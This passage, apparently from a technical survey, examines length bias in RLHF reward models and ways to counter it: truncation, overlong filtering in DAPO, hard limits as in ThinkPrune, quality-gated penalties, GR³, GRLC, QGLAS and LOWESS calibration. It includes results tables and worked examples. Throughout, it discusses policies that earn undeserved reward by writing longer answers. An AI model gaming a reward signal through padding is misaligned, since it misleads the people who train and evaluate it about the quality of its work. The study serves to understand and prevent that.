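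The failures probably occurred because long outputs earned many of the highest rewards. If WebGPT answer lengths are normally distributed with a mean of 100 tokens and a standard deviation of 30, the 124-token threshold excludes about 21% of answers. Given the within-prompt correlation of 0.72, the excluded answers score about one standard deviation above the mean on average. PPO has to learn from the rest, whose scores differ less, and a reward model that has learned little besides length ranks them poorly. If the average length grows to 124 tokens, the rule excludes half of all answers, so the policy can't gain much by writing longer ones.

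The strength of the correlation doesn't explain which runs failed, though, because the run that worked was on WebGPT, where the correlation was highest. The share of outputs replaced may matter. Stack's SFT answers averaged 203 tokens, so many probably exceeded 224 from the start.

The WebGPT average of 127 tokens is slightly above the threshold, so the policy often wrote answers longer than any it had trained on. Replacement doesn't discourage long answers, and a policy that learns to explain more in 110-token answers can carry that habit over to longer ones.

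The ordinary PPO run on WebGPT shows that truncation may do little to limit length when the reward model is learned. Training capped answers at 156 tokens, yet the policy's answers averaged 230 tokens when the evaluation allowed 256. The reward model presumably scored many answers that were cut off mid-sentence, which gave the policy little reason to learn to stop.

### Filtering and soft punishment in DAPO

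Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise. They initially penalized truncated responses, but worried that this added noise to the reward, since sound reasoning that ran out of tokens was penalized like bad reasoning.

Their first remedy, overlong filtering, masks the loss of truncated responses. The second, soft overlong punishment, is the threshold penalty with a buffer zone described earlier. They add it to the reward:

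R_length(y) =

- 0, if len(y) ≤ L_max − L_cache
- (L_max − L_cache − len(y)) / L_cache, if L_max − L_cache < len(y) ≤ L_max
- −1, if len(y) > L_max

L_max is the limit and L_cache is the width of the buffer zone. Yu and colleagues set them to 20,480 and 4,096 tokens, so the penalty starts at 16,384. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A correct answer at the limit gets 0, which is higher than the −1 for a short wrong answer.

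Plain GRPO scored 30% on AIME 2024. Adding overlong filtering raised the score to 36%, then a looser upper limit on probability increases raised it to 38%, and then soft overlong punishment raised it to 41%. Two further changes brought the full system to 50%. The six-point gain from filtering and the three-point gain from soft punishment might be different if the changes were added in another order. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so three points is about one problem, although averaging over 32 attempts reduces the noise.

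These results don't show that dropping long samples would correct a biased reward model. A reward for correct answers has no built-in bias toward length, and Yu and colleagues welcomed longer responses because they allow more complex reasoning. Their filter keeps long attempts from being penalized unfairly, whereas Singhal and colleagues removed long outputs to keep them from receiving undeserved rewards.

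### What a hard limit costs on difficult problems

In *ThinkPrune*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a hard limit to shorten the reasoning of models that already wrote too much. They cut each response to L tokens before checking it, so a correct answer that came after the cutoff received no reward. They also stated the limit in the prompt.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* used this method as a baseline in 2026. The table gives scores after 800 training steps, with average token counts in brackets. The MATH500 problems are generally easier.

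| | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 41.0 (12,885) | 87.2 (5,788) |
| Truncation at 8,000 tokens | 34.8 (6,684) | 87.6 (2,918) |
| Truncation at 4,000 tokens | 32.5 (3,419) | 86.5 (1,438) |

The model trained with the 4,000-token limit scored 32.5 on AIME, 8.5 points below the 41.0 from a separate training run without that limit. The difference was less than one point on MATH500, where a much shorter solution is usually enough. Both runs appear to have started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, which scored 30.0 on AIME before training. The limit therefore prevented most of the improvement that reinforcement learning would have brought on hard problems.

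Hou and colleagues' own results look milder partly because they compare against the model before this training. With a 2,000-token limit, the same 1.5B model's AIME score fell from 29.4 to 27.0, while its average over four benchmarks went from 56.8 to 56.9. They also chose the shortest checkpoint whose accuracy on earlier AIME problems had dropped by no more than a tenth.

The loss was larger for DeepScaleR-1.5B, which had already been through reinforcement learning. Its AIME score fell from 40.3 to 33.3, while its MATH500 score fell only from 88.5 to 86.1. Lowering the limit in stages, from 4,000 to 3,000 to 2,000 tokens, kept the AIME score at 36.5 with slightly shorter answers on average. Staging did not help the much larger QwQ-32B.

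Test answers often exceeded the training limit. After training with a 2,000-token limit, the first 1.5B model still averaged 7,574 tokens per AIME problem.

A hard limit can also stop the model from learning anything from difficult prompts. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that early in training, all 16 responses to nearly half of the prompts got zero reward, mostly because they ran past the limit. GRPO gives every response to such a prompt an advantage of zero. Later, all 16 responses to about 40% of prompts were correct, so the model learned nothing from those prompts either. The model's responses settled at around 2,000 tokens even though the limit was 4,000.

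They argue that the loss of accuracy comes from the optimization, not the length limit. Their recipe replaces prompts on which all responses get the same reward, standardizes advantages over the whole batch, and allows larger increases in the probability of unlikely tokens. They report that with these changes, DeepSeek-R1-7B regained all its lost accuracy while its answers were over 70% shorter.

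*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, which proposes a competing method, reports a smaller recovery in its tests of the released models. The 7B version scored 49.5 on AIME 2024, compared with 52.4 before training and 57.1 for ordinary GRPO, though it used about a quarter of the starting model's tokens. On MATH500, it scored 93.2, slightly above both. Better optimization seems to recover part of the accuracy lost to a hard limit, but not all of it on the hardest problems.

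### Whether masking lets length grow

Masking truncated responses can make responses lengthen faster during training, though the maximum generation length still caps them. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on programming problems and varied the share of truncated responses they masked. With higher shares, length grew faster and leveled off closer to the limit. Masking 30% was enough to make length grow as fast as it did with full masking. Full masking also made accuracy rise quickly and then fall.

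Li, Huang and colleagues wanted longer outputs, so they kept masking but restricted it. They mask only a random share of the truncated responses that are either correct or unfinished, and whose last 128 tokens don't repeat the previous 128. Looping responses therefore still get their low reward. Training was more stable than with full masking or none, and final accuracy was higher.

Earlier experiments suggest that the effect of filtering depends on the length limit. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) compared training with and without overlong filtering on Qwen3-8B models. Filtering made answers longer with a limit of 20,000 tokens and shorter with 8,000. At 20,000 tokens, the truncated responses were more often repetitive text that never ended, so the filter mostly removed bad examples that training could have discouraged. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that filtering helped at 8,000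 tokens, but at 32,000 a model trained without it gave shorter answers and performed better. However, Li, Huang and colleagues saw faster growth from masking with a default limit of about 8,000 tokens, so the task and the model must matter too.

If truncated responses are left in the update, a policy can learn to keep its responses within the length limit. *PAEC* (2026) capped responses at 3,072 tokens, and truncated answers rarely earned a positive reward. About a tenth of responses hit the cap at the start of training, and that share fell as training continued.

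Responses can grow longer even when their training signal is removed. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) measured response length on problems that a model always solved, where GRPO's advantages are all zero. Responses to these problems still grew longer because updates from other problems changed the same weights.

All of these experiments used checkable answers. With a length-biased reward model, overlong responses tend to score above average, so masking them should slow the growth in length, as replacement did on WebGPT.

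Masking too many responses can also stall training. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, describes a run in which many sound responses reached the limit. Masking them removed most of the batch and left too few differing rewards in each group, so learning stalled with nothing in the loss to show why. Verma recommends tracking the share of responses masked, and raising the limit if long answers are normal for the task.

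## Penalties that depend on the quality of the answer

A fixed per-token penalty rewards brevity even when the answer is bad, so a policy that can't solve a problem can still increase its reward by ending its answer early. Several methods avoid this by making length affect the reward only, or mostly, when the answer is good.

### Penalizing only correct answers

When a program can check the answer, the simplest fix is a gate, which applies the length penalty to correct answers and leaves wrong ones at zero. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, give a correct answer the reward

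1 − α · σ((len − mean len) / s_len)

The mean and standard deviation (s_len) cover only the correct answers to the same problem, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. With α = 0.2, a correct answer of average length earns 0.9 and even an extremely long one earns at least 0.8. Any α below 1 gives every correct answer a higher reward than every wrong one. Because the penalty depends on length relative to other correct answers to the same problem, a hard problem that needs 10,000 tokens doesn't incur a larger penalty than an easy one that needs 500.

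DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was trained for 100 steps on 3,200 mathematics problems. With α = 0.1, its answers on a standard problem set shrank from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and accuracy fell by 1%. With α = 0.2, its answers were 77% shorter on grade-school problems than those from a run without the penalty, but only 22% shorter on AIME 2024.

*Kimi k1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes a length term that depends only partly on whether the answer is correct. The term runs from +0.5 for the shortest answer in the group to −0.5 for the longest. It always applies to correct answers, but applies to wrong answers only when it is negative. A short wrong answer therefore gets no bonus, but shortening a long wrong answer still raises its reward. The Kimi team switched the term on only after an initial phase of training, because it could slow early learning. *Tackling Length Inflation Without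 Trade-offs* reports that training collapsed under this rule, and attributes the collapse to still penalizing wrong answers for length.

Applying a length reward to wrong answers as well as correct ones can make answers longer. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compared a length reward for correct answers only with one for all answers, and the second led to lower accuracy and longer outputs. The paper's explanation is that a short wrong answer and a long correct one then get similar rewards, which weakens the pressure to shorten correct answers.

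The exact form of the gate may matter less than its strength. Nohara and colleagues compared Arora and Zanette's rule with two others on one 1.5B model. The first alternative multiplies a per-token penalty by the share of the group's answers that are correct, so harder problems are penalized less. The second gives shorter correct answers more weight but keeps the training signal positive for all correct answers. The relationship between accuracy and length was similar under all three rules. Their samples also suggest why some shortening can raise accuracy. With longer outputs, the most common answer to a problem was right more often, but individual attempts matched it less often.

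### How wrong answers and standardization distort the gate

A gated penalty also changes the group average, so it can weaken the reinforcement of a correct answer that is no longer than average. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct and average 1,000 tokens. Each correct answer earns 1 point minus 0.0003 per token, and incorrect answers earn 0. A correct answer of average length then earns 0.7 and the group mean is 0.175, so its advantage before standardization is 0.525, compared with 0.75 without the penalty.

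Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, call this effect dilution of the length baseline, because wrong answers contribute zeros to the average length penalty. In the example, dilution lowers the advantage of all four correct answers by 0.225. This narrows the gap in advantage between correct and wrong answers, but doesn't change the gap between short and long correct answers.

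One remedy computes two advantages. The first compares correctness across the whole group, and the second compares length among correct answers only. The method multiplies the length advantage by the share of correct answers and subtracts the result from the correctness advantage. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, it reached an average accuracy of 68.5% on four mathematics benchmarks with 4,908 tokens per answer. Training without a length term reached 68.1% with 6,061 tokens, and GRPO with a linear penalty reached 64.6% with 4,747.

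GRPO's division by the standard deviation is a more likely cause of most of the linear penalty's losses than dilution. The largest loss was on grade-school problems, where answers shrank from 1,683 tokens to 421 and accuracy fell from 81.2% to 76.1%. Models solve most of these problems, and dilution disappears when every answer in a group is correct. The division, however, magnifies even a tiny length term when all the answers tie on correctness. Arora and Zanette had left the division out because of this effect, and when they put it back, length fell quickly and accuracy fell with it. Peng and colleagues' method also uses an estimator without it.

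The division may also explain a poor result that *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* reports for Arora and Zanette's reward. After 800 steps, the 1.5B model scored 60.5 on MATH500 with α = 0.2 and 76.0 with α = 0.01, compared with 87.2 for ordinary GRPO. The paper attributes this to a different division, in which length is divided by its own standard deviation. On easy problems, the answers become so similar in length that a few extra tokens count as an extreme deviation. But these experiments used GRPO's standard estimator, and accuracy stayed low even when α was 20 times smaller, as one would expect if standardization largely cancels α.

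### Scaling the reward instead of subtracting from it

A learned reward model offers no such gate, because its zero point is arbitrary and no score marks an answer as correct. Developers could pick a threshold, but the penalty could then reverse the ranking of answers on either side of it. If answers that score above 0.7 can lose 0.1 for length, a long answer that scores 0.72 ends up with 0.62, below one that scores 0.69 and is not penalized. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* tried several thresholds with a learned reward. All of them led to lower rewards than ordinary GRPO, and answers became shorter than the starting model's usual length.

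The paper's own method, published in March 2026, is GR³ (Group Relative Reward Rescaling). It multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks as the answer gets longer relative to its group:

r′ = r · S, where S = 1 / (1 + α · len / mean len)

With pass-or-fail rewards, this is the same as a gate, since a wrong answer scores zero whatever its length. With graded rewards, the penalty grows with the original reward. At α = 0.33, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%. The extra length lowers the reward by 0.135 points if the original reward is 0.9, but by only 0.03 if it is 0.2.

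The same proportionality appears in the advantage. Before standardization, the advantage is r · S minus the group mean of r · S, which expands to

r · (S − mean S) + mean S · (r − mean r) − cov(r, S)

The last term is the same for every response in the group. The middle term is the ordinary quality comparison, scaled down slightly. Length enters through the first term, which multiplies it by the response's own reward, whereas the additive formula multiplies it by the fixed α.

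As with dividing by length, padding would move a negative reward closer to zero, so the rule works only if rewards are never negative. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* therefore converts raw scores to values between 0 and 1:

r = σ(raw score − raw score of a reference answer to the same prompt)

The subtraction also removes the arbitrary zero point.

To choose α, the paper requires a hypothetical answer with the group's highest reward and average length to have a non-negative advantage, which means r_max / (1 + α) ≥ mean r′. Other good answers can still have negative advantages. A short calibration run at the start of training finds the largest α for which at least 99.9% of groups meet the condition. The paper drops groups in which every answer earns the highest reward, since they can't meet the condition unless all the answers are equally long.

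The chat experiments used Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the reward model. The table gives scores, with average token counts in brackets. Only the AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled.

| | Arena-Hard-Auto | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 66.6 (1,139) | 40.1% (737) |
| GRPO | 85.8 (2,374) | 33.9% (1,993) |
| GR³ | 85.9 (1,377) | 44.1% (859) |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 77.2 (1,171) | 50.2% (778) |
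| GRPO | 90.6 (2,343) | 53.5% (1,670) |
| GR³ | 92.8 (1,178) | 55.8% (765) |

A score that isn't adjusted for length can be misleading. Ordinary GRPO raised the 4B model's Arena-Hard-Auto score by 19 points but lowered its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval by six, whereas GR³ raised both.

For chat, α was only 0.00133, about 250 times smaller than for mathematics. At that value, doubling an answer's length from the average lowers its reward by about 0.13%. The logistic conversion probably explains how so weak a penalty could halve the length of the answers. Early in training, answers score about as well as the reference. If two of them have raw scores one point below and one point above it, their rewards are 0.27 and 0.73, a gap about 700 times as large as the penalty for doubling the length. Once the policy clearly beats the reference, rewards are close to 1 and differ little. Two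 answers that lead by five and seven points get 0.993 and 0.999, a gap only about four times as large as the penalty for doubling. This explanation fits the training curves, in which length rose at first and then fell.

### Length control in NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano

NVIDIA used a different rule to train a released model. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes RLHF with a generative reward model, a language model that reasons about two responses before scoring each from 1 to 5. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt. The reward model compares each response with the next, and the last with the first, which takes 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair.

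Responses grew quickly, mostly in the reasoning before the final answer. The reward model scores only the final answer, so NVIDIA distinguishes this growth from reward hacking. The policy apparently generated longer reasoning to write better answers, but chat prompts seldom need so much reasoning. Correcting the reward model's length bias would not have addressed most of this growth.

NVIDIA's method, Group Relative Length Control (GRLC), measures the reasoning and the answer separately. Each part gets a weight

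w = 1 − (len − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

which is 1 for the shortest in the group and 0 for the longest. GRLC subtracts the group's average weight, multiplies the result by 0.5 and adds it to the reward. The response with the shortest reasoning gets another 0.5 if its quality score is at or above the group's 80th percentile, and the same goes for the one with the shortest answer.

Only these last two bonuses depend on quality. The main term is simply additive, so a poor response gains as much from brevity as a good one. Dividing by the range also makes the shortest and longest answers differ by half a point, whether they are 10 tokens apart or 1,000. A response that is shortest in both parts and earns both bonuses gains two points over one that is longest in both, which is a large margin on a five-point scale. NVIDIA reports that verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss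 of accuracy.

### Letting quality decide the sign

Weng and colleagues object to both methods because they change the reward before GRPO-style training computes advantages. If δ is the amount that a length term adds to a response's reward, the advantage before standardization becomes

(r − mean r) + (δ − mean δ)

The advantage of a response with δ = 0 still changes when other responses in its group get bonuses. If its reward exceeds the group's pre-bonus average by less than the mean bonus, its advantage becomes negative, and training discourages an answer it would otherwise have encouraged.

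Their alternative, from September 2026, is Quality-Gated Length Advantage Shaping (QGLAS). It computes the advantage A from the quality rewards alone and then adds a bonus:

A′ = A + b · h

The factor h is zero unless the response has a positive advantage and is shorter than L_ref, the average length of all the responses with positive advantages. When both conditions hold, h = 2 · (L_ref − len) / L_ref, capped at 1. For example, a response 10% shorter than L_ref has h = 0.2. Since the bonus is never negative and goes only to responses with a positive advantage, it can't change the sign of any advantage.

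The strength b is the same for the whole group. With standardized advantages and the main settings, it is

b = (s_all / s_r) · (0.6 − 0.3 · s_pos / s_all)

Here s_r is the standard deviation of the rewards, s_all is the highest reward minus the 25th percentile, and s_pos is the reward gap between the best and worst responses with positive advantages. The method caps s_pos / s_all at 1. Brevity therefore counts for less when the good responses clearly differ in quality.

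### One group under three rules

Suppose a policy writes four responses to a prompt that average 200 tokens in length. The table gives their standardized advantages without a length term, with an additive penalty of 0.001 per token, with GR³ at α = 0.33, and with QGLAS.

| Response | Reward | Tokens | No length term | Additive | GR³ | QGLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 300 | +0.93 | +0.76 | +0.72 | +0.93 |
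| B | 0.8 | 150 | +0.56 | +1.02 | +0.93 | +0.96 |
| C | 0.7 | 300 | +0.19 | −0.25 | −0.03 | +0.19 |
| D | 0.2 | 50 | −1.67 | −1.52 | −1.62 | −1.67 |

Under all three rules, the concise answer B overtakes the slightly better but longer A. The additive penalty also helps D, a short, bad answer, and turns C's advantage negative. Doubling the penalty to 0.002 would give C and D the same reward of 0.1, although C's original reward is 0.5 higher. Under GR³, D gains much less from its brevity. Doubling α to 0.66 would still leave C with about twice D's reward. But C's advantage also turns slightly negative under GR³, because C is long and only a little better than average.

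QGLAS changes only B's advantage. A, B and C have positive advantages, so L_ref is 250 tokens. B is 40% shorter than that, which gives it h = 0.8. The 25th percentile of the rewards is 0.575, so s_all is 0.325. With s_pos = 0.2 and s_r = 0.27, b is 0.50 and the bonus is 0.40. The four advantages then sum to about +0.4 instead of zero, so the policy gets a small net push towards the answers it sampled.

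### How often signs change, and whether it matters

With graded rewards, responses often score just above the average, as C does. This helps explain why, in Weng and colleagues' test on stored responses, GR³ changed the sign of 11.73% of advantages with graded rewards, compared with 0.30% with pass-or-fail scores. The 11.73% is the average of three results at α = 0.3: 5.08% with a learned reward model, 11.54% with a language model as judge and 18.56% with a judge that followed a list of criteria.

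These rates come from a much larger α than the 0.00133 used in the original chat experiments. The setups differ because Weng and colleagues centre the raw scores on the group's median and halve them before the logistic conversion, which keeps rewards from clustering near 1. In their setup, an α as small as the original would probably not shorten answers much. Every α they trained with passed GR³'s calibration test, so the test doesn't prevent these reversals.

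To test whether the reversals did harm, they trained Qwen3-4B with GR³ and corrected only the advantages whose sign had changed. Setting those advantages to zero raised the share of the quality gain that was kept from 75.5% to 86.8%, with answers of almost the same length. Restoring their original values raised it to 80.0%. The reversals therefore account for some of the lost quality, but much less than the whole gap to QGLAS.

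The main comparison matched the methods at about 30% compression relative to training on quality alone. Scores are averages over instruction following, difficult user requests and creative writing.

| | Qwen3-4B score (tokens) | Gain kept | GLM-4.7-Flash score (tokens) | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.5 (3,792) | | 43.0 (6,571) | |
| Quality only | 32.0 (4,207) | 100% | 60.3 (7,199) | 100% |
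| GR³ | 29.2 (2,824) | 75.5% | 55.1 (4,780) | 70.2% |
| GRLC | 29.1 (2,877) | 74.9% | 54.8 (4,935) | 68.3% |
| QGLAS | 32.3 (2,845) | 102.0% | 60.0 (4,904) | 98.4% |

On Qwen3-4B, QGLAS beat both other methods by two to four points with each of three random seeds. The GLM-4.7-Flash results come from one training run per method. In a direct comparison of answers of similar length, where 50 is a tie, QGLAS scored 58.7 against GR³ on difficult requests and 65.9 on creative writing.

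Both parts of the design contributed. On Qwen3-4B, the share kept fell to 74.6% when short answers earned a bonus even if their quality was below average, to 83.4% when long good answers were penalized as well as short ones rewarded, and to 82.0% when b was fixed.

The averages combine very different results across tasks. Most of Qwen3-4B's gain came from creative writing, where quality-only training raised the score from 16.5 to 48.2. On instruction following, the same training lowered the score from 29.2 to 26.9, and QGLAS lowered it further to 26.0. On difficult requests, quality-only training raised the standard score by 5.4 points but the length-adjusted score by only 1.6. Most of that gain thus came with longer answers, much as in the 2023 experiments. The length-adjusted score was 15.0 before training, 16.6 after quality-only training and 17.3 after QGLAS, but the last two are too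 close to distinguish statistically.

QGLAS takes the sign of every advantage from the reward model, so it inherits any length bias in that model. If padding lifts a mediocre answer's reward above the group average, QGLAS still reinforces that answer, and a concise answer that the bias pushes below the average gets no bonus. Weng and colleagues treat a flawed quality reward as a separate problem. Their learned reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, penalized padding in Fein and colleagues' mathematics test, so their results may not carry over to a reward model with as strong a length bias as the 2023 models had.

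## Post-hoc calibration: fitting the reward's dependence on length and subtracting it

Post-hoc calibration tries to remove the length bias that QGLAS and the other quality-dependent penalties inherit from the reward model. It estimates the average score at each length from a large set of responses that the reward model has already scored, then subtracts that average from each response's score. This doesn't require changing the reward model or collecting new preferences.

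Huang and colleagues proposed the method in 2024. It assumes, as a per-token penalty does, that a score is quality plus a bias that depends only on length. The gap between two responses then splits in the same way:

r₁ − r₂ = (q₁ − q₂) + (b(len₁) − b(len₂))

If responses of every length are equally good on average, the average scores at two lengths differ only because of the bias b. Subtracting from each response's score the average score at its length therefore removes b and leaves the difference in quality between responses. Huang and colleagues measure length in characters.

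### Averaging over nearby lengths

Few responses have exactly the same number of characters, so the simpler version of the method averages the scores of all responses within d characters of the one it is correcting.

In the egg example, answer A has about 80 characters and scores 1.2, while answer B has about 480 and scores 1.7. Suppose responses of around 80 characters average 0.9 and responses of around 480 average 1.6. Subtracting these averages gives calibrated scores of 0.3 for A and 0.1 for B, so A now scores 0.2 higher than B instead of 0.5 lower.

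The result depends on d, the distance in length within which responses are averaged. A small d leaves few responses to average, and a large d mixes lengths at which the bias differs. Huang and colleagues set d by intuition to the average difference in length between paired responses, and left a pair uncorrected if fewer than 10 responses fell within that distance.

The local average is also biased at the ends of the length range. Suppose scores rise by 0.002 per character, d is 300, and lengths are evenly spread. The shortest response has only longer neighbours, so their average score is about 0.3 points above what is typical for its own length, and calibration subtracts that much more than it should.

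### The LOWESS version

The main version of the method uses LOWESS, which fits a separate straight line around each response and gives more weight to responses of similar length.

1. **Choose the window.** Take the fraction f of all responses that are closest to i in length. This fraction is the bandwidth. Let D be the distance to the furthest of them.
2. **Weight the neighbours.** Response j gets the tricube weight w_ij = (1 − (|len_i − len_j| / D)³)³. A neighbour halfway to the edge of the window has a weight of 0.67, and one nine tenths of the way has a weight of 0.02.
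3. **Fit a line.** Find the c₀ and c₁ that minimize Σ w_ij · (r_j − c₀ − c₁ · len_j)². The expected score for response i is r̂_i = c₀ + c₁ · len_i.
4. **Reduce the weight of outliers.** After fitting every response, compute each error e_j = |r_j − r̂_j| and the median error s. Response j gets the robustness weight δ_j = (1 − (e_j / 6s)²)², or zero if its error exceeds 6s. An error of three times the median gives a weight of 0.56.
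5. **Fit again.** Repeat step 3 with the weights δ_j · w_ij, then recompute the errors. Huang and colleagues did this three times on their larger datasets.
6. **Subtract.** The calibrated score is r_i − r̂_i.

The local line largely fixes the problem at the ends of the range because it follows the slope instead of assuming the bias is constant within the window. The window is narrow where many responses have similar lengths and wide where few do. The robustness weights prevent a few outstanding answers from raising the expected score at their length, so those answers keep most of their lead.

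Huang and colleagues used f = 1/3 for sets of about 151,000 and 300,000 responses. In the larger set, each line therefore used 100,000 responses, and calibration took 30 seconds on one CPU. For RewardBench, which has only 5,970 responses, they used f = 0.9, which produces a much smoother curve.

The method also works for a judge that only compares pairs. If GPT-4 gives the longer answer an 80% chance of being better, the Bradley-Terry formula converts this to a margin of log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 points. LOWESS then fits such margins against the difference in length. If the expected margin for that difference is 0.9, subtracting it leaves a calibrated margin of 0.49, which corresponds to a 62% chance.

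### Where the three assumptions fail

Subtracting the fitted dependence on length assumes that answers of different lengths are equally good on average. Suppose instead that on technical questions each extra character adds 0.001 points of real quality and 0.001 points of bias. Average scores then rise by 0.002 points per character, and calibration subtracts the whole increase. A typical 1,000-character answer gets the same score as a typical 200-character one, although it is better by 0.8 points.

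Calibration can also leave length bias in place. Huang and colleagues imagine adding a request for concision to every prompt. True reward should then fall with length, though they write that it should rise. If it falls by 0.001 per character while bias adds 0.001, the average score does not change with length, so calibration subtracts nothing and the whole bias remains. Zhao and colleagues, whose correction also aims for zero correlation between reward and length, likewise doubt that human preferences are fully independent of length, since people often favour detailed answers and sometimes ask for them.

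**Calibration needs enough data at each length.** Suppose one response in a set of 6,000 has 10,000 characters and the others have at most 3,000. LOWESS fills the long response's window with the nearest third of the data, but those neighbours are all at least 7,000 characters away and have tiny weights. The fitted line therefore passes almost exactly through the long response's own score, which makes its calibrated score close to zero regardless of its quality. The local-average version would leave its length bias uncorrected.

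Fitting a smooth curve assumes that the bias changes slowly with length. If a reward model adds one point to any answer over 500 characters, a smooth curve has almost the same height at 490 and 510 characters, so two equally good answers of those lengths still differ by nearly a full point after calibration. A sharp bend causes a milder version of this problem. The curve that Zhao and colleagues found bends at about 100 tokens, and a wide smoothing window would round off that bend.

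### Subtracting more or less of the curve

Huang and colleagues add a constant γ that sets how much of the fitted curve to remove:

r′ = r − γ · r̂(len)

Setting γ = 0 leaves the scores unchanged, and γ = 1 subtracts the whole fitted curve. In the technical-questions example, half of the slope is bias, so γ = 0.5 removes only the bias. For the concise prompts, no value of γ helps because the fitted curve is flat. If the bias there were 0.0015 per character instead, scores would rise by 0.0005 per character and γ would have to be 3. The right γ therefore depends on how quality varies with length, which we can't determine from the scores alone.

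A per-token penalty is the special case in which the curve is a straight line and the developer guesses its slope. Calibration measures the slope instead, so if all scores are ten times as large, the fitted curve is too, and γ doesn't need to change. If the reward model tends to give longer answers lower scores, the curve slopes downwards, and subtracting it raises the scores of long answers relative to short ones.

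Unlike a length penalty, calibration needs a representative set of scored responses, which is easy to get when a reward model labels stored samples for DPO. During reinforcement learning, the fitted curve can go out of date as the policy's answers change, just as a measured slope can.

Removing a large length component also acts like a higher β, unless the rewards are standardized. If reward and length correlate at 0.72, subtracting a fitted line shrinks the standard deviation of the scores to √(1 − 0.72²), or 69%, of its original value. This is equivalent to raising β by 44%. Lamparth and colleagues describe a variant that corrects for this change of scale.

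Huang and colleagues also tested applying a penalty of 0.001 per character before the LOWESS fit. This gave different results from LOWESS alone in several tests, although in theory the penalty should have no effect. A local line reproduces any straight line exactly, so the penalty lowers the fitted curve by the same amount as the scores and leaves the differences between them unchanged. Since the results did change, their implementation presumably doesn't match this description.

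### A trend that exists only between prompts

The most serious problem comes from pooling responses to different prompts. Suppose prompt A asks for a short explanation and prompt B asks for an essay. Each prompt has two answers, and length makes no difference to the score within either prompt. The table uses a straight line instead of LOWESS to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Answer | Tokens | Score | Pooled fit | Calibrated score |
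|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, shorter | 100 | 1 | 0.82 | +0.18 |
| A, longer | 200 | 1 | 1.29 | −0.29 |
| B, shorter | 500 | 3 | 2.71 | +0.29 |
| B, longer | 600 | 3 | 3.18 | −0.18 |

The fitted slope is 0.0047 points per token, which comes entirely from the difference between the two prompts. Calibration subtracts 0.47 points more from the longer answer to each prompt than from the shorter one. The pooled correlation between score and length falls from 0.97 to zero, but the reward now has a bias against length that it didn't have before. At β = 0.04, this bias would reduce the longer answer's probability relative to the shorter one's by a factor of about 130,000 under the optimal policy.

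LOWESS with narrow windows would avoid the error here, but only because no answers have between 200 and 500 tokens. Suppose three more prompts fill the gap, with answers of 200 and 300 tokens that both score 1.5, 300 and 400 that both score 2, and 400 and 500 that both score 2.5. The average score is now 1 at 100 tokens, 1.25 at 200, 1.75 at 300, 2.25 at 400, 2.75 at 500 and 3 at 600. Subtracting even a curve that passes through all these averages lowers the longer answer to each prompt by 0.25 to 0.5 points relative to the shorter one.

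This example doesn't violate Huang and colleagues' first assumption if the margins compare answers to the same prompt, as in their definition of the dataset, because all of those margins are zero. But the estimate compares average scores across prompts, and those averages can differ for reasons unrelated to length.

One reason is the arbitrary constant that Bradley-Terry training leaves in each prompt's scores. Suppose a second reward model gives both answers to prompt B a score of −1 instead of 3. It ranks every pair the same way as the first model and leads to the same optimal policy, but the pooled slope is now −0.0047, so calibration would favour the longer answers by 0.47 points. Lamparth and colleagues state more generally that a shift that depends only on the prompt changes the fitted slope but not the optimal policy.

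A fit pooled across prompts can also miss a real bias. Suppose the two answers to prompt A score 0 and 0.2, and the two to prompt B score −0.05 and 0.15. The longer answer scores 0.2 higher for each prompt, but the pooled slope is zero, so calibration would leave the bias in place.

Fein and colleagues found that Huang and colleagues' method cut the pooled correlation between reward and length, averaged across five reward models, from 0.316 to 0.037 without reducing the average within-prompt correlation.

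### Fitting within prompts

Comparing answers only with other answers to the same prompt fixes this. If the fit is a straight line, its slope is the within-prompt slope used earlier as a starting value for the per-token penalty. In the table above, every score equals its prompt's average, so the slope is zero and calibration leaves the scores unchanged.

For a curve, the model is

score = prompt's own constant + b(length) + remainder

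Developers can fit the prompt constants and the length curve in turn. They first estimate each prompt's constant as its average score and subtract it, then fit a LOWESS curve to the remainder. Next they subtract that curve from the original scores, recompute the constants, and repeat until neither the constants nor the curve changes much. This requires at least two answers of different lengths per prompt. Huang and colleagues' DPO data had five answers per prompt, so it would have allowed this.

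*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a related correction to evaluate trained models. It measures each answer's score and length in standard deviations from the average of a reference model's answers to the same prompt. It then fits one line across all prompts to predict score from length, subtracts the part of the score due to length, and converts the result back to the original scale. Suppose the reference answers average 300 tokens with a standard deviation of 50, and score 0.10 on average with a standard deviation of 0.02. A 400-token answer that scores 0.15 is then 2 standard deviations above average in length and 2.5 above average in score. With a fitted slope of 0.3, the corrected score is 2.5 − 0.3 × 2 = 1.9 standard deviations above average, or 0.138 on the original scale.

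Within-prompt fits are noisier, because answers to one prompt differ less in length than answers to many. If lengths vary a quarter as much within prompts as across the whole set, the same precision takes about 16 times as many responses, other things being equal. (Removing the differences between prompts also removes some noise, which recovers part of that loss.)

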